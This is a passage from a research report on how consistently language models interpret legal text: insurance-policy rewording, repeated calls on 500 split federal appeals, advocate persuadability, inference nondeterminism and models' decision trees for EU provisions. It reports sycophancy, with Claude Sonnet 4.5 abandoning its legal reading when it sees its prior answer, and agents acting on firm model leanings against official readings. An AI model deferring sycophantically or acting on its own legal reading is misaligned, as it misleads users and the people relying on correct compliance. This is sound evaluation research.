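| Llama-1B-Inst | 138 / 0 | 56% | 0.01 | 38% |

GPT-4 had the best fit of all 15 models, and Llama-70B-Inst was the only other one with an R² above 0.5. But the second steadiest model was Llama-8B-Inst, which rejected every claim on the plain question and so agreed with the human majority in only 54 of the 138 disputes (39%). A model that leans towards one verdict however the question is worded will do fairly well on a test of wording sensitivity, even if its answers are not useful to a policyholder.

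GPT-4's 83% is generous because Purushothama and colleagues already had the human answers when they chose the cut-off, which a judge or an agent with a new dispute would not. But with 30 answers per dispute, the human share has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points either way, so even a model that perfectly captured public opinion would not reach an R² of 1.

GPT-4 disagreed sharply with the public in one dispute. Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage (Δ = 0.85), but only 17% of people favored it. The prompt may partly explain the gap. It directed the model to the meaning of "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house is clearly one. The people probably objected to treating paint as water.

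Whether 83% is good enough depends on the comparison. *Prompting from the bench* discusses a 2025 study by Eric Martínez, which used disputes that American courts had already decided. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can match the public's reading at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their results are broadly compatible with his, but think judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning of its errors.

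Martínez's comparison is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that courts are better at this. It matters less for agents, because the errors of many judges are partly independent and those of one model's instances are not. GPT-4's fitted line makes the difference concrete. From its slope and cut-off, the expected share of people who say "covered" is about

$$0.565 + 0.26\,\Delta$$

When GPT-4 is certain that a policy does not cover a loss (Δ = −1), the line predicts that about 30% of people would still say it does. When GPT-4 is certain of coverage, the line predicts that about 17% would not say the loss is covered. A thousand instances of GPT-4 with the same prompt would therefore agree where a thousand people handling similar claims would divide. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a related pattern in 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to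 align with people's, but varied less and leaned further towards governments and corporations.

### What the nine forms leave out

The choice of models is the most obvious limit. Apart from GPT-4, none had more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), and half had no training in answering questions. On the plain question, Llama-1B never gave either verdict a probability above 29%, so at least 42% always went to words that were not an answer, and its choice between the two verdicts can hardly be called a legal judgment.

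Purushothama and colleagues chose models fresh from pretraining because Judge Newsom had argued that chatbots can reveal ordinary meaning by virtue of learning from so much ordinary writing. If that were enough, these models should have done well, and they did not. The experiment is good evidence against Newsom's argument. It is much weaker evidence about commercial products, which developers have trained in many other ways. GPT-4 was the only commercial product tested, and it was the most consistent model.

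Some of the question forms are hard to answer. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that "Do you disagree with the following statement: Steve is not covered" is difficult even for people, and they included it partly to test how models handle convoluted phrasing. The simpler "Is Steve not covered?" is also ambiguous in everyday English, because someone who answers "no" may mean that he isn't. On some negated forms, Llama-70B-Inst's probabilities ran opposite to the human answers, as one would expect if the model had missed a "not". A model could reverse its answer in this way even if it handles the word "accessory" well.

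The double negative may account for much of GPT-4's inconsistency. Of all the forms, it moved GPT-4's probabilities furthest from those on the plain question, by 0.56 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). At the extreme, it could have caused one dissenting verdict in each of the 133 disputes where GPT-4 was not unanimous. GPT-4 would then have given the majority verdict about 92% of the time across the other eight forms. The 92% is an upper limit, but GPT-4 may have been noticeably steadier on questions a lawyer might actually ask than the 82% suggests.

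The survey asked people only whether the insurance covered the loss, so there is no human figure to compare with the 82%, and it would be unfair to assume that people would have scored 100%. Having a group of people answer all nine forms would have shown how much of the inconsistency comes from the forms.

The experiment also made each model answer in its first word. A model that can write before it answers might notice the "not", quote the definition and apply it to the GPS system. Most agents work that way, so the experiment probably overstates how easily a change in grammar would mislead them. Wording can still matter in longer tasks. In Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Llama-70B-Inst broke trading rules at very different rates when only a company's name changed.

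All the disputes concern insurance, and their text has been public since 2023. A model may have seen them in training, which would tend to inflate its agreement with the human answers.

### Do current models still change their answers?

The closest study to a direct retest is a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider. According to *Prompting from the bench*, they collected new human judgments on similar insurance disputes and used fewer question forms to test GPT-5 with and without reasoning (text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers). With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and stronger models have replaced it, so this result is better evidence of a trend than of how today's models behave.

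Two other studies from 2026 tested whether rewording changes a model's answers, one using questions about facts and mathematics and the other using moral dilemmas. A third shows how often people agree on easy questions. None of the three is a legal test. A model could do well on the first two and still interpret a statute inconsistently, because a hard legal case may have no single right answer.

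In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematics datasets, using settings that remove chance from the choice of words. For each question, they compared the result on the original wording (correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted) with the most common result across all the wordings. The share of questions where the two differed, which they call the mismatch rate, reached just over 23%.

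The overall scores showed little of this. On one set of factual questions, the small Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% whether Faghih and colleagues scored its answers to the original wordings or its majority results. Between the two, 23% of the individual results differed, but gains on some questions offset losses on others. The method could also miss changes, since two different wrong answers to a factual question both count as "incorrect".

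The 23% comes from two of the smallest models in the study. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, had mismatch rates of about 14% and 9% on the factual questions and 3% and 5% on the mathematics. Larger Qwen-3 models were generally more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning improved consistency on average, but considerable instability remained. Imperfect paraphrases probably caused a little of the variation. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, two automatic filters removed those that seemed to change the meaning, and human checkers agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of the pairs they examined. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter filters and reached the same conclusions.

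*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten moral dilemmas, each in two wordings. Each model judged the dilemmas with reasoning at a low setting and again with it off or at a minimum. In both settings, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of the ten dilemmas. Overall, the verdict changed in six of 100 comparisons.

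This is far better than anything in the insurance test, but ten pairs are very few. A model that reversed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still have about a 6% chance of reversing none of the ten. Some of the flips may not have come from the wording. When Madur sent identical prompts three times, the verdict varied on between 0 and 7 of 100 dilemmas, depending on the model and setting. Many of the dilemmas were also not close calls for these models, since all five gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 with reasoning off or at a minimum, and ten pairs cannot show how often rewording would change the verdict on a close one.

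Neither study had people answer the reworded questions, so neither shows how consistent a human reader would be. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions meant to be easy for people, offers a partial comparison. Four people answered each of 136 questions without web search, calculators or help from a language model. Individual answers were right 91% of the time, and all four people were right on 86 questions, or 63%. Both figures are inflated because Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four got right. On the full set of 315 candidate questions, 80% of individual answers were right.

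The 63% measures how often different people agree on the right answer. Calling a model less consistent than a human reader would require knowing how often a single person gives the same answer after a rewording, which this figure does not measure.

The newer results make it likely that recent models are much steadier than those in the insurance test when a question has a clear answer and the rewording is natural. It is less certain how steady they are on contested legal wording, and GPT-5's poor fit with people's judgments suggests that models can become steadier without becoming more accurate. Lower sensitivity to wording can also make noncompliance more correlated, because a model that gives the same reading under any phrasing would repeat a mistake in every product built on it, rather than only in those whose instructions trigger it.

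## Five hundred split appeals, asked repeatedly and argued differently

The insurance experiment reworded each question and read the models' probabilities directly, which left out chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, instead asked each question 20 times in identical wording and counted how often the answer changed. Their 500 questions were hard because each had divided the judges who decided it. The paper came out as a preprint in January 2025 and later appeared in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law.

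### Twenty identical calls

Each question comes from a case that a panel of three federal appeals judges decided two to one. Such cases produce a majority opinion and a dissent, so a competent judge has argued each side in writing. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme excluded very long decisions, disputes under state law, and very short decisions, which tend to rest on simple procedural points. They then had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into five paragraphs, three with the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. o1 also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the published opinions in training. It was told to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at who had won.

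One question concerns a Colorado statute that barred people from obtaining records of traffic and alcohol charges to use for direct advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery program argued that the statute violated their freedom of speech. The model is told to think step by step about which party should prevail and then, in a second prompt, to name one.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three leading models of 2024 each of the 500 questions 20 times at temperature zero, making 10,000 calls per model. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

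| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Share | Calls that matched the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The Colorado question was unstable for all three. GPT-4o split 12 to 8, Claude 11 to 9 and Gemini 10 to 10.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried o1 on 50 of the questions. OpenAI fixes its temperature at 1, so some variation was likely, but o1 was unstable on only 14 (28%, ±12 points). If o1 and GPT-4o were equally stable, there would be a 4% chance of seeing a gap this large. That does not make o1 96% likely to be the more stable model, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude. The result still suggests that a model that reasons at length can be more stable even when its word choices are more random.

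The paper compares the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post after settling a custody dispute with a coin toss. The comparison is a little harsh, because a legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. In the Colorado case, the legal test is whether a limit on commercial speech goes further than the state's interest requires. The answers differed on whether it did, much as two judges might disagree.

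Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice the 11.5 expected if each model's instability were independent of the others'. The correlations between the models' stability scores were small, from 0.12 to 0.18. If instability mainly reflected how close a case was, the models should have been unstable on mostly the same cases.

### Why identical calls differ at temperature zero

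Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only guess why identical calls at temperature zero gave different answers, because the models were proprietary. Engineers have since traced much of this variation to rounding and server load.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

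An instance's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though no information passes between their requests. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and their software chooses an efficient order of additions for the size of the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still give a user different results, because the user doesn't control which batch a request joins. Horace He shows in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that a more common explanation, that a graphics processor's many cores may finish their work in an unpredictable order, is largely wrong for language models. A processor that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result to the last digit.

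The differences are tiny and usually change nothing. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) examined 32,640 word choices by a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which processed each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The top word changed 62 times (0.19%), always where the top two words' scores were within 0.05 of each other. When they processed the same texts alone a second time, nothing changed. In a separate comparison of number formats, bfloat16, a coarse format, produced 320 changes, a finer format produced 45, and full 32-bit precision produced none.

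If each word has a 0.2% chance of changing, a 400-word legal analysis has about a 55% chance of changing somewhere ($1 - 0.998^{400}$). After that word, the model is continuing a different text, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the numerical drift carries from one step to the next. In He's experiment, 1,000 requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero for a description of the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but if "narrowly tailored" and "overbroad" were nearly tied, the choice between them could decide a free-speech case.

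Engineers can remove the variation by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. With software that does this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, though a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Atil and colleagues also got identical results from a small Llama model by running it on their own machines without the usual optimizations.

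Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead tried to reduce the number of near-ties by training a model to give its top word a larger lead in probability. The share of its answers to math problems that changed with batch size fell from 54% to 38%, but its accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Neither remedy improves the answer. If a provider fixed the order of additions, every instance that received the Colorado question at temperature zero would give the same winner, even if that result depended on rounding.

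### What 20 calls can miss

Twenty matching answers don't show that a model always gives that answer. A model that names the same party 99% of the time has about an 82% chance of doing so in all 20 calls ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$), which would make it look perfectly stable. At 95%, it would still look stable in 36% of tests. Twenty identical answers are enough to rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only a minority answer that appears more than about 14% of the time. A researcher would need about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that appears once in 100 calls.

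The shares in the table therefore understate how many questions can produce both answers. They are also a poor guide to how often a user would get the less common answer, because a 19-to-1 split and a 10-to-10 split both count as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with stability just under 100%.

These calculations assume that the calls are independent, which may not hold if server load causes the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that software switches among a few orders of addition rather than producing new noise on every call. Twenty calls made in a minute of low server load might all use the same order and agree, so a researcher would learn more by spreading them over a week.

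Temperature zero also hides some of the variation that users see at higher settings. A model that would rule for Colorado in 60% of runs at temperature 1 might do so in nearly every run at temperature zero. Claude 3.5's result is therefore probably an upper limit on its consistency in ordinary use.

### Firm answers to questions that divided judges

The stable answers matter more for correlated noncompliance than the unstable ones emphasized in the paper's title. All 500 questions had divided federal judges, but Claude 3.5 named the same winner all 20 times on 447 of them (89%). Its answers matched the court's decision only 53% of the time.

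Claude disagreed with the court, naming the losing party, in about 4,711 of its 10,000 calls. Its 53 unstable questions can account for at most 1,007 of those calls (19 per question), so it must have named the losing party in all 20 calls on at least 185 other questions.

A judge who dissents in a hard case would probably dissent again if asked the next day, so it isn't strange in itself for a model to keep giving the same answer. But the judge sits with two colleagues who can outvote them, whereas a panel of 20 Claude 3.5 instances would usually have been unanimous.

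Blair-Stanek and Van Durme expected the models to score slightly above 50% on questions that had split the judges, because the winner's arguments were probably a little stronger and because each decision moved the law towards the winner. They report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 beat chance and that Gemini 1.5 fell below it, each with a margin of error of about one point. That margin is valid only if the 10,000 calls are independent, but the 20 calls about each case mostly repeat one another. Counting each of the 500 cases once gives a margin of about four points, and none of the three models then clearly differs from chance.

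The test itself may explain part of the poor accuracy. The instruction to give both sides equal strength could have removed whatever made the winning argument stronger. The prompt also asked how a court should decide, and a model asked to predict the actual decision might have done better. Still, a majority's reading is the official one in its circuit even if it won by a single vote, and an agent that acted on these models' judgment would often have gone against it.

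The models agreed with one another much more often than with the courts. Cross-model agreement was 79% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, 72% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and 70% for Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Because there were only two possible winners, these three figures also determine how often all three models agreed. Let $x$ be the share of runs in which they all named the same party. Each of those runs counts towards all three pairwise figures, and every other run counts towards exactly one, so

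$$3x + (1 - x) = 0.7925 + 0.7172 + 0.7001$$

and $x$ is about 0.60. Three coins would all match 25% of the time.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both sided with the court in 43% of runs and both sided against it in 36%. When they agreed with each other, they matched the court about 54% of the time, hardly more often than either did alone. A lawyer who took Claude's agreement with GPT-4o as confirmation would therefore have gained almost no accuracy.

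Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer two explanations for the models' agreement. Reducing a dispute to five paragraphs may have made one party's case look stronger, while the court had the full briefs and record. Alternatively, models trained on similar legal texts with similar methods may tend to give similar answers. If the first explanation is right, the agreement comes partly from o1, which wrote every summary, and lawyers who read only those summaries might lean the same way.

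Asking lawyers the same 500 questions could separate the two explanations. If they also picked the models' preferred party about three quarters of the time, the summaries would be the more likely cause. Summaries by a different model would help too, since a tilt that came from o1's drafting should weaken. Without such tests, the 70% to 79% is weak evidence that the models share a view of the law. Researchers have looked for shared views elsewhere, such as by comparing nine models on ten EU provisions. A tilted summary would still be a practical problem, because agents often work from text that another model has condensed.

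### Fifteen cases with rival advocates

In the 500 appeals, every call about a case contained the same arguments. In practice, the arguments vary with whoever writes them, and most of those an agent receives may come from the business that deploys it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) kept the facts of each case fixed and varied the advocates. Suttle and Lillis assume that a judge should be open to persuasion but should not simply decide for the side with the better advocate, though they don't claim to know the right balance.

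They drew five cases at random from the 500 and prepared ten more in the same way, taking the five most recent split decisions from each of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. For each side of each case, every advocate wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone, and five more after reading a summary of the lawyers' arguments in court.

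In each trial, a model acting as judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. They gave the same prompts to 20 judge configurations that varied in model size and reasoning settings, running 1,200 trials per configuration and 24,000 in total.

If the quality of the arguments made no difference to a judge, each advocate should win about half its trials. For a pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from an even split:

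$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins and $n$ is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. Persuadability is 0 when the advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins. A second measure averages persuadability over all six pairs of advocates.

The average ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, which means the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the less persuadable judges, with averages of about 0.10 to 0.13. DeepSeek's models and Qwen3-32B averaged between 0.14 and 0.20.

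With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed coins would by luck favor one advocate by about eight wins on average, for a score of 0.04 rather than zero. All the results were statistically significant, but the lowest scores are closer to chance than they first appear.

It is less clear which features of the arguments persuaded the judges. In eight contests, an advocate that had read the real arguments faced the same model without them. The better-informed version won more often in all eight, though only one difference was significant on its own, so legal substance seems to have had a modest effect. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 (kappa = 0.12). Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

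As judges, all four Qwen configurations favored the advocate who made more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro configurations favored the one who made fewer. A drafting style that moves every instance of one model towards a reading could therefore move another model's instances away from it.

### Fixed leanings and the order of argument

A judge can have low persuadability because it consistently favors one side or because it doesn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Suttle and Lillis therefore checked whether each judge favored a particular party in a particular case, regardless of who argued for that party. When the advocates had worked from the facts alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored one party to a statistically significant degree in 13 of the 15 cases at both reasoning settings. GPT-5.1 did so in 11 or 13 cases, depending on the setting, and Gemini 3 Pro in 11 or 12. Across all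 20 configurations, the number of such cases ranged from 7 to 14.

Each judge decided about 40 trials per case with these arguments, so a significant result could be anything from 27 wins to 13 up to 40 to 0. Even 27 to 13 is a win rate of about two thirds, higher than the roughly 60% that the better advocate averaged when these large models were judging. The case therefore usually affected these models' decisions more than the advocate did.

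The leanings had little to do with who had won in court. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the actual winner in 6 of its 13 cases, GPT-5.1 at its lower setting in 5 of 13, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher setting in 6 of 12. Fifteen cases are few, but Claude 3.5 showed the same combination of firm leanings and near-chance accuracy on the 500 appeals. The models here are about a year newer, and the arguments they were given changed from trial to trial. Such a leaning is a property of the AI policy, so it would appear in every instance given the case.

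The order in which the two sides appear should not affect the outcome. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the judge. Some of those winners would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis used the share of runs in which each judge, given the facts but no arguments, returned its most common winner. If that share is $c$, two identical runs should differ at most $2c(1-c)$ of the time. The last column of the table applies this formula to their figures.

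| Judge | Winner changed when order reversed | Most common winner without arguments | Most that repetition alone would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 18% | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 93% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 92% | 15% |
| Mistral Small | 35% | 88% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% | 40% |

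The order of the arguments appears to have affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's decisions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer no more than repetition could explain. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order had substantial effects on model outputs, but that is too broad a claim for the most consistent models. Their baseline is also imperfect because it repeats a prompt with no arguments, and a prompt with two opposing arguments may produce more variation. Repeating the full prompt with the arguments in their original order would have settled whether order caused the changes.

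With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 configurations, but this score is misleading. The model resisted good advocates because it failed to weigh the arguments. Reversing the order of the two sides changed its decision more often than random guessing would have. The side presented first still won about half the time overall, so the model probably favored the first position in some cases and the second in others.

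A further experiment replaced the hearing with an argument from one side. The judges first decided each case without arguments, then received GPT-5.1's argument for the party they had rejected. When the argument came in a fresh prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% of trials with the larger reasoning budget and 18% with the smaller. When it followed Claude's first answer in the same conversation, the rates rose to 55% and 66%. GPT-5.1 switched less often when it could see its first answer, in 6% to 11% of trials instead of 17% to 19%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behavior to sycophancy, a tendency to defer to the user that training for helpfulness can produce.

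How firmly Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds a reading of the law could thus depend on the product it is used in. An agent that reads a statute once and acts would mostly keep the model's initial leaning, while one that reports its reading to a user who objects might often abandon it. If thousands of deployers object for the same commercial reason, their agents could all move in the same direction.

### Repeat runs with current models

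The late-2026 studies that repeat identical requests to newer models use easier tasks than split appeals. In the contract-reading test by Zhang and colleagues, for example, Gemini-3.5-Flash did not change its answer to an identical request on any of 30 contracts. With a sample that small, the model could still change its answer on nearly 10% of such contracts. Taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for Gemini-3.5-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

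*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) used a task closer to applying a statute. Six low-cost models judged whether a counselor in an emotional-support conversation had met or violated a written rule, or whether the rule did not apply. Han and Kim sent the same request three times for each of 36 constructed cases, at the default temperature and with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Agreement between the repetitions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano and at least 0.85 for the other four.

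They also worded each rule in different ways without changing its meaning. One version might begin with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice"), while another stated the duty first and then made an exception for clients who had asked. Drafters of statutes regularly use both forms. The models reached different verdicts under the two versions in 14.9% of cases when the rules were in Korean and 11.0% when they were in English, and at least one verdict in each such pair must be wrong.

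Some errors came from misreading a negation. One rule required that the counselor not finish the final turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, then ruled that this violated the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most stable of the six on repeated requests, still changed its verdict between equivalent rules in 4% to 6% of the constructed cases. Sonnet may have had an advantage, because a Claude model drafted all the rules and cases and no person reviewed them before the experiment.

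Han and Kim found no clear difference between how much models agreed within a company and across companies, although they had expected more agreement within a company. With Korean rules, the average kappa between two models was 0.70 within a company and 0.69 across companies, and with English rules it was 0.75 in both cases. On this task, switching to another company's model would have brought no more variety than switching to a different model from the same company.

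Neither the contract test nor the counseling test shows how current models would behave on questions that divide judges. The closest figures come from Suttle and Lillis's runs without arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned its most common winner in 95% to 97% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 89% to 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89% to 92%. These figures cover only 15 cases, and newer models have replaced all three.

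Researchers can't repeat the test of 500 appeals on Claude Sonnet 5 exactly as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme designed it because, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature setting. A new test would have to use the model's default sampling, which an agent built on it would also use. At 300 calls per question, enough to catch most answers that appear once in 100 calls, the test would take 150,000 calls for each model.

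## Nine models' readings of ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn each of ten EU provisions into a decision tree. A logic solver then listed the fact patterns on which any two trees for the same provision reach different results. This compares whole readings, whereas a model's answer about one dispute shows only how it reads a law on one set of facts. A provision with 12 yes-or-no conditions allows 4,096 combinations of facts, so two models could agree on every case a researcher thinks to ask about and still disagree on many others.

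### From a provision to a list of disputed cases

Vernie and Grabmair explain the method with an invented rule about personal data. Its first paragraph lets a company keep data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The second requires deletion if (a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has asked for erasure. They deliberately put neither "and" nor "or" between the two grounds.

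Tree A treats either ground as sufficient. Tree B requires both, and it also splits the erasure request into two channels through which a person can make one. To compare the trees, a model (Claude Opus 4.6) first groups the parts that express the same concept. The two channels in tree B have no partner in tree A, so the comparison stops at the request itself. Let $b$ stand for a legal basis, $p$ for an expired period and $e$ for an erasure request. The trees let the company keep the data when these formulas are true:

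$$f_A = b \land \lnot(p \lor e) \qquad\qquad f_B = b \land \lnot(p \land e)$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\lnot$ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Legal basis | Period expired | Erasure requested | Tree A: may keep? | Tree B: may keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Either | Either | No | No |

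A table for a real provision would have too many rows, so the solver searches for a combination of facts on which the formulas differ. It drops every fact that it can remove without ending the disagreement and records the rest as an "edge case". It repeats this until the recorded edge cases cover every disagreement. Here it finds two edge cases, the second and third rows. Claude then turns selected edge cases into stories. In one, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records expired last month, but the patient never asked for erasure. The hospital must delete the records under tree A but may keep them under tree B.

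The comparison excludes anything below the last shared concept. If tree B accepted only written requests and tree A accepted any request, the solver would not detect the difference. Vernie and Grabmair therefore report coverage, the share of the two trees that the comparison includes. Here it includes all five parts of tree A and five of the seven parts of tree B, so coverage, the geometric mean of the two shares, is $\sqrt{1 \times 5/7} \approx 0.85$.

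### Ninety trees

The ten provisions include the list of banned practices in the EU's AI Act, the test for unfair terms in consumer contracts, and four articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Each provision has nested conditions and a yes-or-no result. The nine models were frontier models of early 2026, each from a different company, and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received the text of the article and the legal result to decide, and was told to build the scheme a lawyer would use rather than rephrase the statute.

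This produced 90 trees and 360 pairs in which both trees represented the same provision. Vernie and Grabmair set aside the pairs with coverage below 0.4, because trees that share so little usually count as equivalent by default. Of the remaining 304 pairs, about half were logically equivalent, meaning both trees gave the same result for every combination of the conditions they shared. Qwen 3.5's trees differed from those of other models in 32% of its pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 71%. The rates also depended heavily on the provision, and some models differed from all the others on one provision and from none on another.

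Two trees count as non-equivalent if they differ on a single combination of conditions, so an agreement rate of half can understate how similar the trees are. The number of edge cases per differing pair, which ranged from 1 to 58,283, is also a poor measure of disagreement. With 20 conditions, one edge case that fixes only two of them covers a quarter of all combinations, while a thousand that each fix all 20 cover less than 0.1%. Some combinations may also never occur in practice. These figures therefore can't be compared with the 70% to 79% agreement between models on American appeals, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured by counting answers to particular cases.

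A rate of 50% can also occur when large groups of models read a provision identically. For example, if six of the nine trees for a provision were equivalent to one another, and the other three were also equivalent to one another, 18 of the 36 pairs would be equivalent.

Trees that looked alike did not reliably give the same results. Coverage barely correlated with the number of edge cases (rank correlation 0.09), and only 42% of pairs in the top quarter for coverage were equivalent. This makes sense because replacing a single "or" with an "and" keeps all the same concepts but can change the outcome in many cases.

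Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, found a similar gap using an official benchmark. The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether an activity, such as putting up a wind turbine, requires a permit or a notification. Graus took 95 of the site's decision models and had GPT-5.1, with its reasoning switched off, write new versions from the underlying legal text. On average, the new versions gave the official result in 51% to 53% of the test scenarios. Some gave different results even though their structure was close to the official one. A business that relied on such a version could skip a notification that is required according to the government's website.

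### A police system that infers race from faces

Vernie and Grabmair reduced the edge cases to 148 representative ones and discussed two in detail. The first concerns Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, which bans systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as face shape, to infer their race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits. The ban does not cover "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

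In the story, a company called SecureBio sells a system that infers people's race from their facial geometry. It markets the system to national police forces for categorizing biometric data and to forensic pathologists for examinations after death. The system does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets.

The ban applies under four models' trees (Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3) and does not apply under four others (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5). DeepSeek-V3.2's tree had no matching branch. In Gemini's tree, either half of the exception is enough, so police categorization is exempt on its own. In Claude's, all the conditions of the exception must be met, and SecureBio's system does not qualify because it does not operate on lawfully acquired datasets.

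The word "or" in the article supports Gemini's reading, but Recital 30, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports Claude's. It describes a single exception for datasets acquired in line with EU or national law, and mentions law enforcement only as an example of where people might use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, follow the recital. They would let police filter a dataset of suspected child abuse images by age, eye color or scars to help identify victims, treating this as one use of the exception for lawfully acquired data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal commentary, reads the police exception the same way.

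Vernie and Grabmair say that the models' split mirrors a controversy among lawyers, and contrast the Commission's view with a joint statement by civil society groups, AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*. The statement disputes how the two halves of the exception fit together, but it addresses a different question. It argues that even labelling and filtering are exempt only in law enforcement, which would make the exception narrower than the Commission thinks. None of these three commentaries defends the broad police exemption in the other four trees, which are half of the total.

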